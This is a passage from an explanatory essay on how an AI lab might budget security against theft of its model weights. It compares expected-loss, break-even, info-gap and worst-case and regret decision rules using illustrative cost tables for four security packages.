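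A similar problem arises when a lab can't buy security improvements in small amounts. Suppose a lab has an expected loss of 1,000, and the only available improvement costs 900 and stops every attack. The lab should buy it and save 100, even though the price is 90% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their cap depends on having no new fixed costs, but an isolated facility has large ones, and building a tenth of it wouldn't provide a tenth of the protection.

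*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the model to spending that comes in steps. It studies a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. A company gets no credit with customers for spending that falls just short of the next star. In the paper's simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest rating can keep companies at three stars, because moving up to four looks less worthwhile by comparison. RAND's security levels are also steps, so a lab that used a smooth curve could set a budget that pays for one level and half of the next.

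Willemson concludes that the model needs a realistic breach function before it gives real results, not that it is useless. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, and they hold the attempt probability fixed whatever the firm spends, an assumption that later two-sided versions of the model drop. They state that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of an attack, and that the model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, a description that fits the theft of a frontier AI model fairly well.

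### Four packages and two sets of guesses

The lab doesn't need a smooth curve to choose between its four packages. It can average each row of the table directly. Suppose that one adviser puts the chance of an attempt this year at 7% for a criminal group, 2% for a state service and 1% for a top-priority operation, which leaves a 90% chance of no attempt. The expected total cost of Hardened is then

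100 + 0.07 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 6,000 + 0.01 × 9,500 = 385

Another adviser thinks attackers are more interested and puts the three probabilities at 15%, 10% and 5%. All figures are illustrative, as before.

| Package | With 7%, 2% and 1% | With 15%, 10% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 700 | 2,300 |
| Hardened | **385** | 1,325 |
| Restricted | 534 | **1,030** |
| Isolated | 4,040 | 4,200 |

Hardened is the best option under the lower guesses, and Restricted, which costs four times as much to buy, is the best under the higher ones. The calculation rules out Baseline and Isolated in both cases, but the choice between Hardened and Restricted depends on which guesses are right.

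The public record can't settle which guesses are right either. If existing labs are protected about as well as Hardened, the chance of theft at each is roughly 3% a year on the lower guesses and 12% on the higher ones. Thirty lab-years without a known theft are consistent with the lower figure. They would count against the higher figure if every theft became public, but not if half stayed secret.

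The rankings also depend on whose losses the lab includes. If the lab sets the loss at 100,000 to include harm to everyone else, the best buy is Restricted under the lower guesses, at 1,740, and Isolated under the higher guesses, at 6,000. Reasonable disagreements about probabilities and about responsibility for external harm can therefore make any of the three paid packages the best buy.

### The case for guessing anyway

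A defender of expected-loss formulas can accept all of this and still prefer them to the alternatives, since a lab has to choose some budget. If the lab writes down a 2% probability of an attack by a state intelligence service, colleagues can ask where the figure came from, an intelligence official can object to it, and next year's team can change it. Nobody can tell which belief to challenge when the head of security asks for $100 million because it feels about right.

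Explicit probabilities also let the lab combine conflicting advice. If the lab gives the two advisers equal weight, Restricted has an average cost of 782 and Hardened 855, so the lab buys Restricted. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, though it is at least visible.

Gordon and Loeb still defend this approach. In 2026, they and Lei Zhou published a budgeting framework that applies the Gordon-Loeb model to threats from AI (Maryland Smith Research, *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting*, 2026). They recommend generally keeping spending below 37% of the expected loss. The eight obstacles to good budgeting they list include extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach and the difficulty of quantifying catastrophic losses. They respond that a firm can keep updating its estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness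 of its defences as information arrives.

Updating works best for an organisation that gets plenty of information. Suppose the lab starts with equal confidence in the two advisers, then goes a year without an attempt and is certain it would have noticed one. Such a year was 90% likely under the lower guesses and 70% likely under the higher ones. By Bayes' rule, the lab's confidence in the higher guesses falls from 50% to 44%. After five such years it would be 22%, but by then the lab would be protecting a very different model from different attackers. If the lab could have missed an attempt, it should revise its confidence even less.

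A stronger defence is that errors in the inputs may not matter much. Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested this by computing the best way to divide a budget among ten security controls against 13 vulnerabilities, then repeating the calculation with up to 25% uncertainty in the inputs. The best combination of controls changed, but the expected damage hardly did. Average damage, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed between 26 and 29 at the second-lowest budget and varied by at most 0.4 at the highest. In every version of the calculation, a few controls accounted for most of the risk reduction, and the rest were close substitutes.

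This is encouraging for a lab deciding which controls to buy with a fixed budget, but it is weaker evidence about how large the budget should be when the attempt probability is unknown. Fielder and colleagues modeled uncertainty in how well controls work and what they cost, and the 25% they used is small compared with the range of opinion about state attacks.

The Gordon-Loeb example shows how much the size of the error matters. Suppose the true attempt probability is 50%. A lab that estimates 37.5%, a quarter too low, spends 481 instead of 571, and its expected total cost is only about 1% above the minimum. A lab that estimates 5% spends 112, and its expected total cost is 80% above the minimum. Small errors add little because total cost changes slowly near the optimal level of spending, but a tenfold error leaves spending far below that level.

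A lab that distrusts every estimate of the attack probability can also solve the formula for the break-even probability, at which a more expensive security package just pays for itself.

### Many small breaches and one large theft

An expected loss is an average, and averages are most useful to organisations that suffer many similar losses. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models such an organisation, which faces about 60 attacks a year, with each successful attack costing $10,000 on average.

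Attacks tend to arrive in bursts, for example after hackers discover a new weakness, so their model uses a Hawkes process, in which every attack raises the rate of further attacks for a while. The rate starts at 27 attacks a year, jumps by nine after each attack and then decays quickly towards its starting level. The organisation watches the attacks and adjusts its spending continuously. It expects to lose about $395,000 a year without extra security and about $142,000 with the best policy.

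The comparisons with simpler policies are more relevant to AI labs. Callegaro and colleagues found that flexible spending produced up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. But for an organisation that started with no extra security, flexible spending gained less than 1% over a policy that used the correct average number of attacks and ignored the bursts. Flexible spending beat a policy based on the starting rate of 27 attacks, less than half the true average, by about 8% to 11%. In this model, an organisation gains much more from knowing the average attack rate, which AI labs don't know, than from knowing how attacks cluster.

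AI companies face bursts of attacks, as the two breaches at Fireworks show. An organisation that loses $10,000 early in a burst can raise its defences before the next attack. But if attackers steal a lab's weights in the first attack, raising defences afterwards protects nothing of comparable value.

Actual losses also stray much further from the average for the lab than for the organisation with 60 attacks a year. With no extra security, the organisation's yearly losses have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of about 30% of the average, so losses in most years are roughly as forecast. With Restricted and the higher set of guesses, the lab has a 6.3% chance of theft and an expected loss of 630. The standard deviation is about 2,430, nearly four times the average. The lab's expected total cost is 1,030, but it will pay either 400 if there is no theft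 or 10,400 if there is.

A large insurer could ignore this because it would collect premiums from many firms and pay out on a few, so it makes sense for it to be risk-neutral (to care only about the average). Gordon and Loeb assume risk neutrality but call it unrealistic for catastrophic losses. They add that the more risk-averse a firm is, the more it should spend. A lab that would struggle to recover from a 10,000 loss might therefore choose Restricted even on the lower guesses and treat the extra 149 in expected cost as an insurance premium. The lab can't use the expected-loss formula to work out how large a premium is reasonable.

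### Heavy-tailed losses

So far every theft in the example has cost the same amount. The loss from a real theft would depend on who took the model and what they did with it. If a few thefts do far more harm than the rest, losses have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a very large loss falls slowly as the loss increases.

The Pareto distribution is a standard example. If the smallest possible loss is *m*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

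(*m*/*x*)^*a*

where a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The average loss is *m* × *a*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite and an expected-loss formula has no answer to give. Callegaro and colleagues rule this out by assuming that losses have a finite average.

Even a finite average can be almost impossible to estimate. Suppose the smallest loss from a theft is 1,000 and *a* is 1.1. The average loss is 11,000, close to the figure in the worked example, but half of all thefts cost less than 1,900. The worst 1% of thefts account for about two-thirds of the average. An analyst with records of 20 thefts would have an 82% chance of seeing none of the worst 1%, and would probably conclude that the average loss is much lower than it is.

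If *a* is 1.05 instead, half of all thefts still cost less than about 1,900 to 2,000, so typical cases look nearly the same, but the average loss rises from 11,000 to 21,000. With the lower set of attempt probabilities, this increase makes Restricted the better package. Hardened's expected total cost rises from about 414 to 699, while Restricted's rises from about 547 to 681. The lab could not detect this difference in the tail from any realistic number of past thefts.

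A lab's private loss is capped because its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. This cap makes the average loss finite and limits how far the tail can distort a budget based on the lab's own interests. The external loss has no comparable limit, so a lab that includes harm to the public measures the damage more completely but gets an average that is harder to defend.

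## Asking how high the attack probability would have to be

A lab that can't estimate the probability of an attack may still be able to judge whether it is above or below a particular figure. Break-even analysis supplies that figure. For each step from one security package to a more expensive one, the lab calculates the attempt probability at which the extra spending just pays for itself:

break-even probability = extra spending ÷ (drop in success probability × loss)

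Hardened, for example, costs 100 more than Baseline and lowers a criminal group's success probability from 0.60 to 0.10. If a successful attack causes a loss of 10,000, the break-even attack probability is 100 ÷ (0.50 × 10,000), or 2%. If the lab is confident that the chance of a criminal group attacking this year is above 2%, it should buy at least Hardened, and it doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

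The table shows the break-even probability for each step and each attacker. The figures in brackets use a loss of 100,000, which includes harm to everyone else.

| Step | Extra spending | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to Hardened | 100 | 2% (0.2%) | 3.3% (0.33%) | 20% (2%) |
| Hardened to Restricted | 300 | 37.5% (3.75%) | 7.5% (0.75%) | 20% (2%) |
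| Restricted to Isolated | 3,600 | 1,800% (180%) | 240% (24%) | 72% (7.2%) |

A figure above 100% means that the step can't pay for itself against that attacker. On private loss alone, moving from Restricted to Isolated would pay against a state service only if the lab faced 2.4 attempts a year, each threatening a fresh loss of 10,000. The example allows for only one, and a second theft of the same model would cost the lab much less than the first. Against a top-priority operation, the step pays only if the attempt probability is at least 72%, or 7.2% with external harm included. If the loss is ten times larger, every break-even probability is ten times smaller, so a lab that uses this method still needs a decent estimate of the loss.

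Each break-even also assumes that the lab faces only one kind of attacker. A lab that faces several can divide each attempt probability by its own break-even and add up the results. The step pays if the total is more than 1. Take the higher of the two sets of guesses used earlier (15% for criminals, 10% for a state service and 5% for a top-priority operation) and a loss of 100,000. For the step from Restricted to Isolated, the total is

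15/180 + 10/24 + 5/7.2 = 1.19

None of the three probabilities reaches its own break-even point, but together they justify Isolated. A lab that checked the attackers one at a time would wrongly reject it.

### Break-even analysis in government

US federal agencies often have to justify rules whose benefits they can't measure. For example, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Coast Guard said that it could not quantify the benefits of its January 2025 rule on cybersecurity in shipping and ports. It put the cost at about $1.2 billion over ten years, or $139 million a year. If the main benefit were preventing a port shutdown that cost $5 billion (an illustrative figure), the rule would break even by lowering the yearly chance of a shutdown by about 2.8 percentage points.

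White House guidance recommends this kind of calculation, which it calls threshold analysis, when unquantified benefits are likely to be important. Its best-known defender is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes a simplified case, based on real ones, in which an agency wants to spend $900 million on airport scanners. The agency can't estimate the benefits, but a single terrorist attack could cost far more than $900 million, so the agency concludes that even a very small chance of preventing one justifies the purchase.

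The chance of preventing an attack that would justify buying the scanners depends heavily on the size of the attack. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $200 billion. The scanners would be worth buying if they had a 0.45% chance of preventing an attack on that scale. If the typical attack cost $100 million, they would have to prevent nine attacks to be worth buying.

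Mueller and Stewart applied break-even analysis to the whole increase in American homeland security spending after 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45% of the original risk. They considered this generous to the new spending. For attacks that each cost $100 million, the calculation is

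$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear explosion in central Manhattan | One in 30 years |

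Even without a precise estimate of the terrorism risk, readers can doubt that the United States would otherwise have suffered more than four car bombings a day. Break-even analysis is most persuasive when the threshold is this far from anything plausible. Only the nuclear case leaves much room for argument, and Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it specifically. Similarly, a lab that is considering Isolated mainly because of top-priority operations should check whether measures aimed only at those operations would cost less than 3,600.

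Mueller and Stewart also worked backwards from insurance prices to an attack probability. In 2009, the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. This may be too low, since a federal scheme was sharing the insurers' risk. A lab could do the same with a quote for insurance against weight theft, if it found an insurer willing to give one. However, the quote would reflect the chance of a successful theft, not the chance of an attempt alone.

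Sunstein's main argument for the method is that people often know a lower or upper bound when they can't give a best estimate. If a property company needs $800 a month in rent and worse flats nearby rent for $900, it doesn't have to predict what its new flats will fetch. An agency that knows neither bound can sometimes compare the benefit with one the government has already valued, such as a statistical life, which it valued at $9 million at the time.

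Some agencies have neither bounds nor comparisons. If such an agency acts to prevent a financial crisis of unknown likelihood, Sunstein accepts that it is relying on a hunch or opting for precaution. Break-even analysis can then show only that the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least a stated amount. Sunstein still values that result because other people can see the assumption, challenge it and check it as information arrives. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a Yale Law Journal article, also accepts that the method falls short of full cost-benefit analysis but considers it a usable test of whether a measure would improve social welfare.

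### Asking experts for a range

To use a break-even, the lab needs at least a rough range for the attempt probability, and for state attackers it will probably have to ask experts. RAND's expert scores don't provide that range because they concern an attacker's chance of success. The White House guidance that Sunstein quotes suggests techniques such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

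The lab has to ask experts an exact question. If it asks how likely a state is to "target" the lab, one expert may count every suspicious email and another only operations that reach the internal network. A better question is how likely a state service is to make a serious attempt to steal this model's weights in the next 12 months, with a written definition of "serious". Asking for the lowest and highest plausible figures before the best guess also helps, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

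Suppose five experts estimate the probability of an attack by a state service at 1–4%, 2–6%, 5–15%, 10–25% and 12–30%. The lab is deciding between Hardened and Restricted, and for simplicity it considers only this attacker, so the break-even probability is 7.5%. Two of the ranges are below it, two are above it and one includes it. Averaging the five estimates would hide this split. The lab would learn more by asking the two camps what evidence they are relying on, since one may have seen intelligence reports that the other hasn't.

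The lab can make some decisions even when the experts disagree. Their ranges together run from 1% to 30%. The whole range is below the 240% needed to justify the step from Restricted to Isolated on private loss, so the lab can reject that step. If the lab counts a loss of 100,000, it should buy at least Restricted, because that requires a probability of only 0.75%.

The bounds may also be wrong. Farber's reply to Sunstein, *Breaking Bad?* (2014), argues that someone who is too uncertain to give a best estimate may not be able to give reliable bounds either. Officials have a poor record of imagining unlikely disasters. Farber's examples include hijackers using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. Several years without an accident can make an agency more confident that none will happen, and groupthink can lead colleagues to settle on a narrow range and discourage dissent.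 AI labs can make the same mistakes, particularly if they consult only their own security staff. Farber suggests surveying a wider pool of experts, which would reduce groupthink within the agency but not the errors that a whole profession shares.

Farber also warns against asking only whether a harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a very large harm can still justify action. If the lab gives 80% weight to an attempt probability of 2% and 20% to one of 30%, the actual figure is probably below the 7.5% break-even point, but the weighted average is 7.6%, which is just enough to justify Restricted.

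### When the range includes the break-even

A range of 1% to 30% doesn't settle the lab's choice between Hardened and Restricted, because it includes probabilities on both sides of 7.5%. The lab could look for information that would move the whole range above or below 7.5%, such as a government briefing on which companies a foreign intelligence service has been studying. Narrowing the range to between 3% and 20% wouldn't help the lab decide.

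The lab could also look for a less expensive way to provide Restricted's protection. If it cost 250 instead of 400, the break-even would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%. That wouldn't settle the decision for the whole range, but it would make Restricted easier to defend. The estimates behind the break-even need checking too. If Restricted lowered a state service's success probability only to 0.40, the break-even would double to 15%. The White House guidance calls these values "switch points" and advises agencies to vary several assumptions at once as well as one at a time.

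If the range still includes the break-even, the lab needs a way to weigh the two ends. Farber discusses a rule that averages the best and worst expected outcomes, weighted by how pessimistic the decision-maker is. In the example, Restricted scores better if the lab gives the 30% end of the range a weight of at least 22%. This replaces an unknown probability with a choice about how cautious to be. Farber considers the rule more transparent than break-even analysis in such cases because anyone can see the weight.

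### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions under Knightian uncertainty. The decision-maker first sets the worst result it will accept. For each option, it then calculates how wrong its estimate can be before the result is worse than that. This margin is the option's info-gap robustness.

Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, used the theory to define security itself. They treat a country as more secure if it can tolerate a higher probability of attack before its expected loss exceeds an acceptable level. In their model, terrorists can attack by any of *N* identical routes, and the government defends *n* of them, chosen at random. An attack on a defended route always fails. An attack on an undefended one causes a loss *L*, which the government can reduce by spending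 on mitigation, meaning measures that limit the damage. If *p* is the probability of an attack, then

expected loss = *p* × *L* × (*N* − *n*)/*N*

Setting this equal to the acceptable expected loss *M* and solving for *p* gives the highest tolerable probability:

*p* = *MN* ÷ [*L*(*N* − *n*)]

The government can tolerate an attack probability of up to 10% if it defends 60 of 100 routes, a successful attack causes a loss of 1,000, and the acceptable expected loss is 40. If it defends 80 routes, it can tolerate up to 20%.

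For a given budget, a government can tolerate a higher attack probability only if it accepts a higher expected loss, *M*. Halving *M* halves the tolerable probability, and a government that accepts no expected loss can't tolerate any chance of attack. Stranlund and Field also found that the best division of the budget between defence and mitigation doesn't depend on *M*. Doubling *M* doubles the tolerable probability for every division, so the same division remains best. Officials who disagree about the acceptable loss can therefore still agree on how to spend the money.

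Their most surprising result is that a government with a larger budget should spend more on defence and less on mitigation, in absolute terms. In one example that satisfies the conditions of their model, there are 100 routes, each costing 1 to defend, and spending *m* on mitigation divides a loss of 10,000 by 1 + √*m*. The acceptable expected loss is 100.

| Budget | Best spending on defence | Best spending on mitigation | Tolerable attack probability |
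|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 16 | 36 | 8.3% |
| 65 | 40 | 25 | 10% |
| 76 | 60 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 85 | 76 | 9 | 16.7% |

Closing one route removes about 1% of the remaining risk when 84 are open, and about 4% when 24 are open. Defence therefore becomes more productive as the budget grows, while each extra unit of mitigation achieves less than the one before. It therefore makes sense to move money from mitigation to defence as the budget grows. The tolerable probability also rises faster and faster with the budget.

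A lab has fewer ways than a government to limit the damage from a successful attack, because it can't recall a stolen copy of its weights. It may therefore want to favour defence even on a small budget. But attackers in the model choose routes without regard to which ones the government has defended, whereas a capable thief would look for an undefended one. For that reason, a lab shouldn't rely on the model's figures for the value of closing each route.

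### Limits and tolerances in the worked example

The four packages differ in price, so the lab should set its limit on total cost. If it limited only the expected loss from theft, Isolated would always tolerate the highest attempt probability, and the lab would be ignoring the 4,000 it costs. For a lab that faces only a state service, the calculation is

tolerable attempt probability = (limit − spending) ÷ (success probability × loss)

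| Package | Limit of 500 | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.6% | 11% |
| Hardened | 6.7% | 15% |
| Restricted | 5% | 30% |

Isolated exceeds both limits even if the attack probability is zero. Hardened stays within the 500 limit up to a higher attack probability than any other package, and Restricted does the same for the 1,000 limit. At the break-even probability of 7.5% found earlier, Hardened and Restricted both have an expected total cost of 550, so a limit of 550 allows the same attack probability for both. Likewise, a limit of 300 allows a probability of 3.3% for both Baseline and Hardened, which is the break-even probability between them.

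With a single unknown probability, info-gap theory and break-even analysis therefore use the same crossing points. A lab using break-even analysis has to decide whether the attempt probability is above or below 7.5%, while one using info-gap theory has to decide whether its limit is above or below 550. A board may find the second question easier, since it knows the company's finances better than it knows foreign intelligence services. It should still test more than one limit, because a board that chose 500 as a round number would end up with Hardened, but at 600 it would end up with Restricted.

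### The dispute over info-gap theory

Moshe Sniedovich, who began a campaign against info-gap theory in Australia in 2006, calls it a "voodoo decision theory" in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. In its general form, the theory starts with a best estimate and measures how large the error around it can grow before the option breaches the limit. Sniedovich objects that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a rumour. The analysis is local, so an option that withstands errors near a bad estimate may still do badly where the truth lies, and the results are no more reliable than the estimate.

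The complaint about the starting estimate mostly doesn't apply to Stranlund and Field's version, because its range begins at zero. Even if the lab began with an estimate of 2% or 4% for a state service, it would subtract the same number from every tolerable probability, so the order of the packages would stay the same.

When several probabilities are unknown, the lab's estimates of them can change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the lab has a limit of 1,000 and asks how far it could scale up all its attempt probabilities together before reaching it.

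| Starting estimate (criminals, state service, top-priority) | Hardened tolerates | Restricted tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, 2%, 1% | 3.2 times the estimate | **4.5 times** |
| 1%, 1%, 4% | **2.0 times the estimate** | 1.8 times |

Restricted is more robust if the lab starts from the first estimate, but Hardened is more robust if it starts from the second. Sniedovich is right that the result depends on the lab's guess.

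Even with a single attacker, the analysis is local in another way. Robustness measures how high the attempt probability can go before an option breaches the limit, but not how far the option then exceeds it. At a limit of 500, Hardened tolerates a higher attempt probability than Restricted. If the true probability is 30%, both breach the limit, but Hardened has an expected total cost of 1,900 and Restricted only 1,000. Ignoring the size of the breach is acceptable if any breach would be ruinous, as when the limit marks the point of bankruptcy, but not if the board simply prefers lower costs.

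Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a special case of maximin, the much older rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and that Ben-Haim is wrong to present it as radically new. The theory's supporters come close to conceding the mathematical point. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2007) describes a policy maker who maximises the lowest expected utility (how good the results are on average) over a set of probabilities around the best estimates. That is a maximin calculation for a given size of error. The similarity to maximin doesn't make the info-gap answer wrong, and a lab may still find it useful to fix the limit and solve for the error.

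Ben-Gad and colleagues defend the approach because it separates making the best available estimate from deciding how far to trust it. They apply it to a country dividing its defence budget between large conventional forces and smaller high-technology ones, which reduce expected losses but are more prone to catastrophic failure. In their hypothetical example, a policy maker who wants protection against bad estimates chooses a different total budget and mix of forces from one who trusts the estimates. Ben-Haim also says that the theory is most useful when nobody knows how large the error could be. A lab then can't examine the whole range of possibilities, as a global method would require, because it doesn't know where the range ends. This argument is weaker for attack probabilities than for some other applications, since a probability can't be lower than zero or higher than 100%.

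Ben-Gad and colleagues add that an option chosen to maximise expected utility has no robustness if the policy maker insists on achieving the estimated result. In the lab's example, Hardened has an expected total cost of 385 on the lower set of guesses, so any increase in the attempt probabilities would breach a limit of 385. Every option has zero robustness when the limit equals its own expected cost, so it is more useful to compare options at a limit with some slack. At a limit of 800, Hardened can withstand attempt probabilities about 2.5 times as high as the lower guesses, and Restricted about three times as high. A lab that could accept a total cost of 800 therefore has a reason to buy Restricted, even though Hardened is cheaper on the lab's best estimate.

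A lab that doubts its starting estimate can repeat the calculation with other estimates, a check that Sniedovich criticizes the theory for not requiring. In the example, with a limit of 1,000, Hardened is more robust than Restricted only if the estimate makes a top-priority operation at least 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary state operation. The required ratio is higher if criminals are also a threat. Few experts would estimate a ratio that high, given how rare top-priority operations are in RAND's classification. The lab can therefore prefer Restricted without agreeing on the estimate, if the estimate is low enough for Restricted to meet the limit. With the higher set of guesses, Restricted costs 1,030, so the lab would have to raise its limit first.

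## Applying worst-case and regret rules

Every method so far needs at least a range or a starting estimate for the probability of an attack. Around 1950, statisticians and economists developed several rules that need no such estimate. A lab can apply them to its table of total costs, which are again illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| Package | No attack | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation |
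|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Hardened | 100 | 1,100 | 6,100 | 9,600 |
| Restricted | 400 | 600 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 7,000 |

The rules use different parts of this table, and depending on which one the lab follows, it could spend nothing, 400 or 4,000.

### Maximin

A lab that follows maximin finds the worst total for each package and buys the one whose worst total is lowest. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) called the rule minimax because he worked with losses and minimised the largest one. He thought it generally reasonable when prior probabilities don't exist or the decision-maker doesn't know them.

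All four worst totals are in the last column: 10,000 for Baseline, 9,600 for Hardened, 8,400 for Restricted and 7,000 for Isolated. The lab therefore buys Isolated.

Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax choice minimises expected loss given the least favourable probabilities. In this table, those probabilities are a 100% chance of a top-priority operation. A lab that follows maximin therefore spends 4,000 as if it were certain to face the rarest attack on its list. The other three columns don't affect its choice, so it would buy Isolated even if Restricted cost nothing in all of them.

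### When the theft itself is the worst case

The table averages over success and failure, so it hides the lab's worst outcome, which is a successful theft. If the lab applies maximin to that outcome instead of to the averages, its choice reverses.

The reversal occurs because no package rules out theft, and a theft costs the lab the same 10,000 whichever package it has bought. Even under Isolated, a top-priority operation has a 30% chance of success. The worst outcome for each package is therefore its price plus 10,000, so the worst outcomes of the four packages differ only by price.

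| Package | Spending | Total cost if a theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10,000 |
| Hardened | 100 | 10,100 |
| Restricted | 400 | 10,400 |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 14,000 |

Baseline now has the lowest figure, so a lab that cares only about the worst outcome should spend nothing on security. A larger loss doesn't change this. With a loss of 100,000, the worst outcomes run from 100,000 to 104,000, and Baseline is still the best.

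Better defences don't change the lab's choice either, unless they are perfect. If engineers cut every attacker's chance of success against Isolated to one in a million, its worst outcome would still be 14,000. If they cut it to exactly zero, which no lab can guarantee in a real facility, the worst outcome would fall to 4,000 and the lab would buy Isolated.

Maximin is therefore a poor rule for outcomes that a lab can make less likely but can't prevent. The first version avoids this problem because its averages include the success probabilities. A lab that looks at success and failure separately because it couldn't survive a theft should instead compare the packages' chances of theft. For example, it could refuse any package that gives a state service more than a 25% chance of success, which would rule out Baseline and Hardened.

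### The Hurwicz rule

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. He set it out in short notes for the Cowles Commission, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the worst case and scores each option as

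(1 − *w*) × lowest total + *w* × highest total

Some texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, put the weight on the best case instead, so their figures run the other way. For the four packages, the scores are:

- Baseline: 10,000*w*
- Hardened: 100 + 9,500*w*
- Restricted: 400 + 8,000*w*
- Isolated: 4,000 + 3,000*w*

Baseline has the lowest score when *w* is below 0.2, Restricted when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.72, and Isolated when *w* is above 0.72. Hardened never has the lowest score alone, but it ties with Baseline and Restricted when *w* is exactly 0.2.

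These figures match the break-even probabilities for a top-priority operation, 20% and 72%. Every package has its lowest total when nobody attacks and its highest in a top-priority operation, so choosing *w* amounts to assuming that those are the only two possibilities and that the second has probability *w*. Like maximin, the rule therefore ignores the cases in between. For example, Restricted costs 3,700 less than Hardened if a state service attacks, but this difference doesn't affect the lab's score for either package.

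The weight *w* describes the lab's own caution, so no evidence could show that 0.3 is a better choice than 0.5. The lab doesn't need to set it precisely here, because any weight from 0.2 to 0.72 leads to Restricted. But if the lab treats a successful theft as the worst case, each package's score becomes its price plus 10,000*w*, and Baseline wins at any weight because it is the cheapest.

### Equal weighting

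A lab could also give every column the same weight because it has no reason to think one more likely than another. This rule is usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. With a weight of 25% per column, the averages are 6,250 for Baseline, 4,225 for Hardened, 2,950 for Restricted and 4,875 for Isolated. The lab buys Restricted because it has the lowest average.

Unlike the previous two rules, this rule uses the whole table, but it is less neutral than it looks. It implies a 75% chance that the lab will face a serious attempt this year and a 25% chance that it will face a top-priority operation, whereas the more worried of the lab's two advisers put those chances at 30% and 5%.

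The weights also depend on how the lab divides up the attackers, so splitting a column changes them even if the lab has learned nothing new about the danger. Suppose the lab gives a separate column to each of seven countries that could mount a top-priority operation. The table then has ten columns, and Isolated wins with an average of 6,150 against 6,220 for Restricted. If the lab instead split "no attack" into 19 different reasons that attackers might have for staying away, Hardened would win.

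In this example, only a rather contrived list would change the result, so Restricted's lead is fairly secure. A lab with closer figures should try a few reasonable ways of grouping attackers before it trusts an equal-weight average.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing each option with the best choice for the situation that arises. A package's regret is its total cost minus the lowest total in the same column. If a state service attacks, for example, Restricted has the lowest total, 2,400. Hardened totals 6,100, so its regret is 3,700. A lab that follows minimax regret finds the largest regret for each package and buys the package whose largest regret is smallest.

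| Package | No attack | Criminal group | State service | Top-priority operation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 5,400 | 6,600 | 3,000 | 6,600 |
| Hardened | 100 | 500 | 3,700 | 2,600 | 3,700 |
| Restricted | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | **1,400** |
| Isolated | 4,000 | 3,400 | 2,100 | 0 | 4,000 |

Restricted is never more than 1,400 worse than the best available choice. Isolated could turn out to be 4,000 worse, if nobody attacks.

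The two rules differ most in how they treat the last column. A top-priority operation costs the lab at least 7,000 whatever the lab buys, and regret excludes that unavoidable amount. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, complained that people who overlooked this difference thought the regret rule "ultrapessimistic". He had heard it described as assuming that nature is malevolently opposed to the decision-maker. Attackers are opposed to the lab, but they won't necessarily choose the attack that costs it most.

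*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) explains Savage's further objection that maximin can lead people to ignore even extensive information. Suppose an intelligence agency could tell the lab exactly which attacker, if any, to expect this year. A lab that follows maximin would pay nothing for the briefing, because it might reveal a top-priority operation. The lab would then buy Isolated and face a total of 7,000, the same worst case as without the briefing. A lab that follows minimax regret would pay up to 1,400, because with the briefing it could always buy the right package. A lab that minimises expected cost would pay up to 225 on the lower set of guesses used earlier (7% for criminals, 2% for a state service and 1% for a top-priority operation).

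Parmigiani argued in 1992 that minimax regret can also make some relevant experiments worthless. Sadler finds this problem less severe than under maximin, because one can always devise an experiment that someone minimising regret would pay for, whereas under maximin sometimes no experiment has any value. Even people who use ordinary probabilities sometimes have no reason to pay for a relevant experiment.

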